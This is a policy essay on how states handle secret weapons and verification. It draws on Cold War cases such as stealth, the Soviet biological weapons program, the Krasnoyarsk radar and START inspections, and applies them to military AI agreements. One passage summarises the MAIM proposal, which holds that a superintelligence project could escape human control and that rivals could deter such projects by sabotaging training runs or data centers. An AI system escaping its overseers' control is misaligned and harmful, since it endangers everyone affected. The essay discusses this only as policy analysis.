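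Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. A rival could then watch for forbidden attacks without inspecting any software. But it would learn of a violation only after the harm was done, and it might never notice that someone was reading its messages.

### When states reveal a secret weapon

States sometimes reveal secret weapons on purpose, usually to frighten a rival, because a weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. But some weapons work only while they are secret, because a rival that knew about them could fix the weakness they exploit. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) examines how states handle this choice in peacetime. A state gains by revealing such a weapon if the political benefit, such as deterrence, outweighs what it would lose when the rival responds.

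Long explained their test in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from *International Security*, the journal that published the article. The choice to hide or reveal a capability depends on whether the state has another way to do the same job and how quickly the rival could fix the weakness it exploits. A state should hide a capability that it can't replace and the rival could easily counter, but it can safely reveal one that it could replace and the rival would need years to counter. The other combinations are harder to judge.

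In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this ability secret because it had no good substitute and expected that the Soviet navy could counter it. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, eventually gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability and believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines. Admirals began to discuss it openly in Congress. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the American advantage would be too hard to overcome.

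A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. For example, Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, says a navy could convince a rival that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance without releasing the technical data. He adds that total secrecy has a military drawback, because crews may never get to practice with a hidden weapon in realistic conditions. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes a designer of American war games who calls such weapons "magic pixie dust", because players without access to the relevant SAPs have to trust that they work.

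### The stealth announcement of 1980

On August 22, 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not intercept. Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) quotes him calling stealth "a major technological advance of great military significance". He made the announcement after reporters had published leaks about the program, and said that denying it was no longer credible. *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details* (Burt, 1980) reports that he also argued that confirming the program would help protect its details.

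Ronald Reagan, then running against President Carter, accused Brown of exposing a closely held secret to distract voters from a "dismal defense record", the Los Angeles Times later reported in *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing*. Republicans said the leak had given the Soviet Union as much as ten years' warning, according to the news report *F.B.I. probe of leak*. A House subcommittee concluded that the announcement was "a serious mistake" and had seriously damaged American security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*.

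By 1988, the damage looked smaller than the critics had feared. The CIA judged that knowing about stealth had helped Soviet planners anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research. It had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure, though it could have missed one. Still, the episode fits Green and Long's test fairly well. The United States had no substitute for stealth, but the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild much of its air defense to counter it.

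Green and Long describe claims that the Pentagon fed Soviet intelligence false information about how stealth worked while letting it see that the technology was real. Such deception may have protected the secret and strengthened deterrence, but it also gives any rival a reason to doubt what the Pentagon chooses to reveal. If Beijing received documents showing that the swarm program had ended, it would have to wonder whether they were part of a similar operation.

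The announcement may have deterred Moscow, but it is unlikely to have reassured it. Brown had told Soviet leaders that American bombers could get past their defenses, and a government that already feared a surprise attack could easily have become more afraid. The Chinese writers in Saalman's study, described earlier, worried about this kind of weapon decades later. A state can use Green and Long's test to judge when disclosure is worth the military risk, but not whether it will make the rival feel safer. To reassure a rival, a state usually has to reveal a limit or a weakness, and those are the facts an enemy could best use against it.

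### What disclosure could cost in AI

Advantages in software are especially easy to lose. Long's example of a secret a state should keep is a flaw in a rival's software, which the rival might fix by changing a few lines of code. The cipher flaw is the same kind of secret.

Disclosing a lead in AI could also speed up a rival's program. A government that learns a method works has less reason to hesitate over funding it, much as Sputnik settled American doubts about satellites. The disclosure could instead discourage the rival, as the US Navy hoped when it talked about tracking Soviet submarines. Discouragement seems less likely in AI, because a rival may be able to copy a new training method much faster than the Soviet Union could rebuild its shipyards.

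Disclosing a list of AI sites could invite sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose to base deterrence on the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his coauthors begin with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A state that built it first might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In either case, rivals would have good reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training through cyberattacks, and finally attack its power supply or bomb its data centers. Since each government would expect this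 response, none would try to race ahead alone. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough for this standoff to exist already. To keep it stable, the paper recommends building data centers away from cities, making clear which actions would provoke which responses, and giving rivals more insight into AI projects.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, agreements fail when monitoring makes a state easier to attack, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on that vulnerability to make states hold back. A map of American data centers would let Beijing both check for a forbidden project and choose targets. The Pentagon might accept that risk if China were equally exposed and sabotage reliably affected only the forbidden project. It would be much less willing if the same data centers also ran its logistics or missile warning.

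The main objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that rivals can't deter a project they don't detect. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that intelligence agencies would probably watch chips and data centers, and could miss a breakthrough from better algorithms. Progress might also be too fast for rivals to detect and respond to in time, and the heavy spying that MAIM requires could itself cause a crisis.

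SAPs make the problem worse because a government could train a secret model on machines that also do ordinary work, and only people inside the program would know which job was which. Rivals could also mistake ordinary work for secret training. In the earlier belief calculation, such a false alarm somewhat reduced rivals' trust in the United States, but under MAIM it could lead them to attack a harmless data center.

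Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. The largest training runs use enormous amounts of electricity and involve many people, any of whom a rival might recruit or hack. A government might hold back if it saw even a moderate chance of losing a project worth billions. This is a reasonable answer for very large projects, but it doesn't help with the cipher flaw, because once a small team had found it there would be nothing left to sabotage.

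### Which secrets a state could afford to give up

The cost of disclosure depends on what a rival could do with the information. For military AI, the secrets run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Secret | What it could tell a rival about restraint | What the state could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for using the swarm | Whether an officer must approve each attack | Little, though an enemy might try to jam the officer's link to the drones |
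| The existence of a program that the press has already exposed | What the two governments could negotiate about | Little, if the technical details stay secret |
| The cancellation of a program | That the state gave up something it could have had | Little, unless another program uses the same technology |
| The location of a large data center | Where to look for a forbidden project | Little in peacetime, since satellites can see the building; much more if the rival plans sabotage |
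| Test results | Whether the swarm obeys its limits | A guide to the conditions in which it fails |
| The swarm's software | How it chooses targets, if experts can work that out | The rival could copy it or learn to fool it |
| A flaw in the rival's cipher | That the state was willing to give up an advantage | The whole advantage |

Washington could disclose much of what is in the top half of the table without weakening its forces. But these disclosures would be weak evidence of restraint, because a cheating government could make them just as safely. Beijing would learn more from test results and software, which the Pentagon has sound military reasons to withhold. Even full disclosure of the cipher flaw would prove little, since Beijing could not know whether the Americans had found a second flaw and kept it secret.

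## How did secret weapons programs shape rivals' beliefs in the past?

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks while reporters watched. Many Soviet officers assumed that the real program had moved elsewhere. Over the next two decades, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program any country has had, violating a treaty it had signed, and denied that the program existed.

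Two other cases are nearly as well known: a set of secret American germ projects that reporters exposed in 2001, and a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that also broke a treaty. All three show how officials reason about a rival's secrets, but they can't show how often secrecy causes distrust. Historians can study these cases only because the secrets came out, and there is much less evidence to study when a rival quietly believed a promise. In both Soviet cases, the secrecy also hid real violations, so it is hard to tell how much of the distrust came from the secrecy and how much from the cheating.

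### The American promise that Moscow doubted

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare and confine its research to defense (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). The top secret order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also permitted research into "those offensive aspects" of germs that the military needed to understand to plan its defenses. The exception was reasonable, because nobody can design a good mask or vaccine without knowing how an attacker would spread the disease. But an outsider could easily mistake such research for work on a weapon.

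In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from Britain's original draft. Without inspections, neither country could check what the other was doing in its laboratories.

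No one has found evidence that the United States kept an offensive biological weapons program after 1969. From 1965, however, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. Leitenberg writes that after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing the program. These messages, which contradicted the president's promise, continued for more than a year. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of them only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

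Two accounts brought the deception to public attention around 2000. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a former CIA analyst, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in its use of Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who secretly worked for the United States. The journalist David Wise described the case of Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant whom the FBI had put in the path of a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. According to a second-hand summary in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Cassidy's false information mostly concerned chemical weapons, so his case is weaker evidence about biological weapons.

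*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes many of the other reasons Soviet officials had for doubt. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 an American army journal had published an article about "ethnic weapons", diseases designed to harm only some races. A similar article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant official approval, so Soviet readers may well have thought this one reflected American policy.

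The KGB, the Soviet security service, also encouraged disbelief. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the program. All who had worked in the secret laboratories recalled compulsory briefings at which KGB officers said that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found these briefings crude.

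Others were persuaded, including Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet program who later defected. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," he writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*. Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons site, but this did not reassure Alibek and his colleagues, who knew that a weapons program could hide behind medical research because their own did. In terms of the earlier belief calculation, they put the chance of detecting a hidden program close to zero, so failing to find one barely changed their beliefs. A state that cheats successfully may find other states' promises especially hard to believe.

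It is less clear whether the most senior Soviet leaders shared this belief. Alibek came to think that they had known all along that the American program had ended, and had used the American threat to motivate people like him. Zilinskas also assumes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this. Both men infer it from how the system worked, since the Soviet files on the decision are still secret.

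### What the Soviet Union did about it

The Soviet leadership approved a new biological weapons program in about 1971, while preparing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. Its older program had stagnated, and some officers wanted to close it because they thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. According to Zilinskas, two men did most to save it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who was well connected in the Communist Party, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military program, probably argued that the Americans had moved their weapons work into companies and universities rather than ending it.

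According to Leitenberg, the Soviet biological weapons program had 40 to 50 facilities that could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. People who worked at the highest level of the program needed a special clearance. Zilinskas writes that the secrecy was even stricter than for nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons, unlike biological weapons, were legal.

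American deception may have made this worse. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book. The Soviet documents that historians have obtained don't mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier.

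There is some evidence that Soviet suspicion predated the false messages about Nixon's promise. Garthoff found an archive index that referred to a Soviet decree of August 1967, which by his account ordered chemical and biological preparations in response to reports of a large American program. The American program was real at that time. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were both looking for a reason to expand the Soviet program, so the later messages were probably a useful argument for them and not the main cause. If so, a deception meant to waste Soviet scientists' time still did serious harm by helping to justify the expansion.

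### Salt and a water tower

Some Soviet officials changed their minds in December 1991, when a group of thirteen, including Alibek, inspected four American sites. Alibek's account is from memory, but it broadly agrees with *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British biological weapons expert who took part in the visits to all three countries.

Before the Soviet team left Moscow, a military intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs of suspicious buildings. One was a round structure at Fort Detrick in Maryland that looked like a chamber for testing germ weapons. When the team insisted on seeing it, they found a pile of gray powder. The Americans said it was road salt, and a Soviet colonel tasted some and agreed. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, another colonel stopped the bus and climbed a structure to confirm that it was a water tower.

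Alibek also noticed that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had two thousand. In an old waste-treatment building at Pine Bluff, he picked up a notebook from the dusty floor and saw entries from 1973. Scientists in a former bomb-filling plant talked for hours about their transplant research. By then he was sure that the American program had ended.

The military members of the team disagreed. According to Kelly, the Soviet side pointed to the old storage bunkers and production equipment and claimed that the United States had kept its weapons program in reserve. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match Western accusations. Alibek reports that before the trip Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a colleague to come back with evidence of weapons whatever he saw. Alibek heard this second-hand, but if it is true, the visit could never have satisfied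 Kalinin. The visit did persuade someone who was willing to change his mind and could recognize an abandoned factory.

Even an honest visitor can interpret old equipment in more than one way. Chinese officials who toured a closed laboratory for drone swarms might conclude that the program was over, or that the Pentagon could restart it in a few months.

### The Soviet promise and the failed inspections

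Western governments had suspected Soviet cheating for years but could not prove it. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence, Kelly writes, but not enough to get their leaders' attention. That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He was the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and knew what the laboratories did, which satellites could not have shown.

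The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on May 14, 1990. The Soviet side is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, kept internal papers, which Hoffman (2010) published in translation in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990, the foreign ministry had proposed sharing some information about Sverdlovsk and related questions. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before. The foreign ministry backed down, so staying consistent with earlier lies had become a reason to tell new ones.

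Soviet officials also misled each other. The day after the protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent President Gorbachev what Hoffman describes as a very selective history of the program. Leitenberg says the documents prove that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal while he was denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before that letter. In August 1990 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met US Secretary of State James Baker with talking points that read, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze hinted in his memoirs that he regretted his part in the affair.

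Gorbachev allowed British and American experts to visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, but the negotiations beforehand gave the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Kelly recounts that officials at one institute closed the plague laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technicians admitted that they worked on smallpox, and their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that machines for milling powder were for grinding salt. Their explanation was false and the American one about salt eleven months later was true, but the two would have sounded much alike to someone who could not check them.

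In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the convention, and promised to end it. But new defectors said the work was continuing. That September, under further pressure, Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States known as the Trilateral Agreement. It opened non-military biological sites to visits at any time but left access to military sites for later talks.

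British and American teams made four more visits to Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. They found large production halls in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germ aerosols, and space for weapons-filling lines. These findings confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, although Kelly writes that the teams never found a "smoking gun". Russian officials limited what the teams could learn by defining each site by its legal boundaries. If a neighboring building belonged to another organization, the visitors could enter it only by giving up one of the other sites they were entitled to visit.

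Russia asked for visits in return. Its teams went to two Pfizer plants in the United States, a US government animal disease laboratory, and Evans Medical, a British vaccine company. Evans had packaged anthrax vaccine for soldiers in the Gulf War, and with help from government advisers it showed fairly easily that it had done nothing illegal. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly doubted that the visits had put commercial secrets at risk, but the visits turned much of the American drug industry against inspections.

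The process failed over the military sites, which Russia never opened. The account Russia gave in October 1994 of its past program also fell far short of what the other two governments expected. Western leaders had other things to settle with Yeltsin and gradually stopped pressing him. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer.

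Western views of Russia therefore changed only in part. Aid programs for converting civilian institutes brought in foreign scientists for years, and Leitenberg writes that this produced real confidence that the institutes' work was legitimate. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and Washington has continued to question whether Russia obeys the convention. Kelly thought it remotely possible that Russia had ended the whole program. If it had, it got no credit for doing so because it refused to explain the past.

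Russia has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. From 1998, officers who had helped run the Soviet program revived old stories about American germ warfare, according to CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021). Later accusations focused on laboratories in other former Soviet republics. CISSM notes that most had once been connected to the Soviet weapons program and had become public health laboratories with American help, a conversion that was evidence of disarmament.

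### The germ projects of 2001

On September 4, 2001, the reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the New York Times that American agencies had been doing secret biological research close to the limits of the convention. They described three projects:

- **Clear Vision:** the CIA had a contractor build and test copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, after failing to buy an original. The tests used harmless material, and officials said the copies lacked parts that a working weapon would need.
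- **Bacchus:** a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made only harmless bacteria.
- **Jefferson:** the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a type of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Scientists at Obolensk, one of the old Biopreparat institutes, had described such a strain in a British journal in 1997.

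The United States had promised not to develop biological weapons. It and the other members of the convention had also agreed to exchange annual reports on their defensive research. These reports were not binding and were not public at the time. According to Jenni Rissanen's *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002), diplomats said that the American reports had left out the projects.

Government lawyers had a serious argument that the work was legal. The convention bans germs in "types and quantities" that have no protective or peaceful purpose, so it allows small amounts for testing a vaccine. This argument was probably enough to justify Jefferson and Bacchus. Clear Vision was harder to defend, because a separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no explicit exception for defense. The CIA's lawyers reasoned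 that a model built to measure a threat was not designed for hostile use. Some Clinton administration officials disagreed, and the Times reported the internal dispute.

Nixon's 1969 order had made the same distinction, allowing offensive research that served defense. That distinction depends on purpose, which a rival can't observe. Critics in the arms control community pointed out that if American spies had found Iran or Iraq building a germ bomb, Washington would hardly have accepted that the bomb was for research. They worried that other governments could now use the same excuse, and that secrecy made it impossible to check. Most of them did not claim that the United States was preparing for germ warfare.

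The agencies had some good reasons for secrecy. A report that nobody had noticed the Nevada factory would have been useful to terrorists, and the bomb tests could have taught another government how to build a better bomb. But neither reason obviously justified hiding the fact that the United States was studying these threats. If the United States had declared the projects in general terms, other governments might still have objected, but they wouldn't have learned about the projects from a newspaper.

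The timing made matters worse because, in July 2001, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. Its dislike of the draft was known, but few governments expected it to reject the negotiations too, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the rejection. Officials told the Times that another reason was to protect secret projects. Other governments could then suspect that Washington opposed inspections because of what inspectors would find.

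It is difficult to say how much the disclosures changed what rival governments believed, because no published Russian or Chinese documents show what officials there concluded in private. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the disclosures, and over the following weeks someone mailed anthrax to American news organizations and two senators, which made threat research look more urgent. At a conference on the convention that November and December, American officials accused several countries of cheating, and Iran demanded that accusers supply facts and documents. Less than two hours before the end, the American delegation proposed ending the mandate for the protocol talks, and the conference adjourned for a year. Rissanen observed that by complaining of cheating, the United States had unintentionally strengthened the case for the inspections it opposed.

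No later event settled the matter as Alibek's visit had settled it for him. The Pentagon defended the projects as legal. The government later strengthened its internal reviews of whether such work complies with the convention, but foreign governments do not take part in those reviews. A rival could accept the American explanation only on trust in 2001, and that is still true today.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

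A large radar is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited each superpower's defenses against nuclear missiles. It also required any new radar for early warning of a missile attack to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, because a powerful radar deep inside the country could help guide a forbidden nationwide defense. Such radars take years to build, so limiting them would give the other side plenty of warning of such a defense.

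In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. It was hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of miles of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed. The explanation was weak, because the building closely resembled known early-warning radars and faced the wrong way to track most satellites well.

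The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. American officials agreed much less about what the radar was for. Some feared it was part of a secret plan to defend the whole country against missiles, which would have threatened America's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Others thought it was an ordinary warning radar in an illegal place. Satellite pictures could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not its purpose.

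The United States publicized the violation and eventually refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet Union responded by accusing the United States of violating the existing treaty by modernizing its radars in Greenland and Britain. The United States replied that those sites were exempt because they were older than the treaty. Arms control specialists took this complaint more seriously than the Soviet claim that the Siberian radar was for space tracking, but the complaint did not make that radar legal.

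In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the radar site with a group of experts and a New York Times reporter. They spent several hours in the unfinished buildings and took many photographs. The construction was poor and nothing protected the radar against attack, so it seemed a bad choice for directing a battle against incoming missiles. The congressmen also said the radar was too far from completion to count as a violation yet. The administration rejected that conclusion, and the later Soviet admission supported the administration. But the visitors' judgment about the radar's purpose, which was the more frightening question, has held up well.

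The Soviet Union stopped construction that autumn. It then offered to turn the site into an international space center, and in September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation of the treaty. His claim that the leadership had taken years to learn the full truth is hard to assess, since it was convenient for a member of that leadership. According to later accounts by Soviet officials, planners chose the site because building on the frozen ground farther north would have cost far more. If those accounts are right, American officials were correct about the violation, but those who believed the radar was part of a secret missile defense were wrong.

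Some in the West took Shevardnadze's speech as proof of a new honesty in Moscow. But Pasechnik defected that same month, and nine months later Shevardnadze was still denying the biological weapons program. American satellites had been photographing the radar for six years, so by 1989 the Soviet Union had little left to protect by lying about it. The biological weapons program was easier to hide because Biopreparat still looked like a drug company in satellite images.

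## How have inspectors checked secret weapons and sites without learning the secrets?

While the visits to germ laboratories were failing in the 1990s, American and Russian inspectors were routinely visiting each other's nuclear missile bases. Their job was easier because, to check a limit on warheads, they only had to know how many a missile carried, not how the warheads worked. The host could cover the warheads and still let inspectors count them. Other methods hide more, and one can in principle show that a warhead is genuine without anyone measuring its design.

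### Counting warheads under covers

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2009, and New START did so from 2011 to 2026. New START let each country deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

The two governments first declared to each other the number, type and location of their missiles and bombers, gave each one a permanent serial number, and supplied scale drawings of their bases. They then kept this information up to date by sending notifications, exchanging 1,800 in New START's first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The United States sent one, for example, whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.

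Inspectors checked these declarations on the spot. Each country could make up to 18 visits a year, at most ten of them to bases with missiles or bombers ready for use. *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains how a visit to a missile base worked:

1. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the base they wanted to see.
2. Within an hour of the deadline for naming it, the base had to stop moving missiles and anything big enough to hide one.
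3. When the inspectors reached the base, an escort gave them a written list of how many warheads each missile carried.
4. The inspectors picked one missile.
5. The host put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle, the shell that holds a warhead, and the inspectors counted the covers.

The host had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before it knew which one the inspectors would pick. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, a single random pick would have a 10 percent chance of finding such a missile, and ten picks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

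A large cover might hide two small warheads, so New START let inspectors look at the covers before the host put them on. Under rules for the first START published by the Department of Defense, inspectors were to measure a cover twice and check that the average was within five percent of its recorded size. Inspectors could also watch the silo continuously to make sure nobody removed a warhead before the viewing, according to the US Department of State's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*.

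Some of the covered objects might not be warheads. The host could prove this with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the escort first measured the natural background at least 50 meters from the missile. An object passed as non-nuclear if its count was no higher than the average background count plus four times the square root of that average. If the background was 100 counts, the limit was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Random variation would rarely push a harmless object above the limit, and the inspectors learned nothing about the missile except that one object on it was not a warhead.

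Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the inspection systems for START, New START and the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though undetected violations would not appear in that record. Inspecting declared sites also does little to find weapons elsewhere. Baker describes how inspectors checking that other countries weren't building nuclear weapons once concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their visits, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. An unacknowledged SAP would pose the same problem, because nobody would have declared it.

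### What Russian inspectors saw of the B-2

The B-2 was still a special access program when Russian officials came to look at it. Both governments could accept this because the inspectors were checking things that had little to do with what made the aircraft secret. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. At an air base, inspectors could choose up to three bombers and check how many nuclear weapons were on each, which didn't require knowing how the B-2's shape and coatings scattered radar waves.

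The host also controlled where inspectors stood. They had a right to read a bomber's serial number, but only from a spot the escort chose. If they wanted a radiation measurement of an object on the aircraft, the host could remove the object out of their sight, carry it at least 50 meters away and measure it there. Meanwhile, inspectors could watch or seal the exits so that nobody swapped the object.

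The first START also let a country ask for an open display of bombers within 30 days of a major strategic exercise. Russia did so after the American exercise Global Thunder '09, and the request reached the B-2's home base, Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, according to the base's *509th responds to START agreement request*. The Air Force showed the B-2 to Russian officials again in New START's first year. It had rehearsed such visits at a North Dakota base in the 1990s, where 17 Americans played the Russian inspectors while crews showed them a B-2 and a B-52 loaded with training weapons.

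A Russian expert who walked around a B-2 may well have learned something about its surface. But the aircraft's general shape had been public since 1988, so the visit probably gave away little that was still secret.

### Since New START expired

Inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. The two countries paused them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Both governments still said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

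New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed nothing before the deadline. A separate 1988 agreement, under which they warn each other before launching long-range missiles, did not depend on New START.

Each country can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But satellite images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile, and either country could add some from storage without changing how the missile looks from above. Even if both are still keeping to the old limit of 1,550 warheads, neither can now show it. The last inspections were several years ago, so they are weak evidence of what the missiles carry today.

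### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than START because it lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Any of its 193 members that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supplies the inspectors, and none may come from the accusing or the accused country. Challenge inspections are probably the closest any treaty comes to a right to search for an unacknowledged program.

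The host does get some warning. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reprints the rules, which set these deadlines for a site the host has not declared:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host which site they will visit |
| Within 12 hours after they land | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
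| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary the accuser requested or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the site, where they can watch the exits themselves |
| Within 108 hours | The inspectors get inside |

A host that used all the time allowed would have at least five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. For the first day, it might not have to record who was leaving. Inspectors can later check vehicles at the exits, but not people or their private cars. Five days is plenty of time to remove a laptop, but a short time to remove a nerve gas plant and every trace of its chemicals. Inspectors can also take air and soil samples outside the boundary while they wait.

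The rules do prevent one trick that Russia used during the biological visits, when officials drew site boundaries that left out neighboring buildings. In a challenge inspection, the host may propose a different boundary only if it contains the whole area the accuser asked for. If the two sides can't agree, the host's larger boundary stands, but the inspectors must still get access inside the requested one.

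Once they are inside, the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This is managed access. The rules list seven measures, and the host may propose others:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering displays, stores and equipment
- covering sensitive electronics, such as computers
- logging off computers and switching off screens that show data
- limiting chemical tests to whether particular listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
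- having inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, at random
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain areas

Suppose the Pentagon is developing a stealth coating at a site that another country suspects of making nerve gas. The staff could cover the aircraft panels, lock away the formulas and log off the computers. Inspectors could then test the air and drains for nerve agents without learning the coating's ingredients. Both sides could be satisfied because the secret is unrelated to what the inspectors need to check.

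Random selection works less evenly, because it is much better at finding a production line that spans several rooms than a single workbench. If a building has 20 rooms and inspectors may enter five, they have a 25 percent chance of finding a violation confined to one room. If the violation is spread over three rooms, they have a 60 percent chance of entering at least one of them.

The host must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it covers or closes off is not being used to violate the convention, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. It may take steps to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. Inspectors can't tell from a cover or a refusal alone which of these the host is doing, and American law adds to the doubt. The legislation Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention let the president refuse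 any inspection that might threaten national security, an exemption the convention does not contain.

No country has publicly requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered using one after a gas attack by Syrian government helicopters killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018, and called the idea a venture into "uncharted territory". Some countries practiced such inspections while negotiating the treaty, and the Conference on Disarmament lists a Spanish report on a 1992 trial run.

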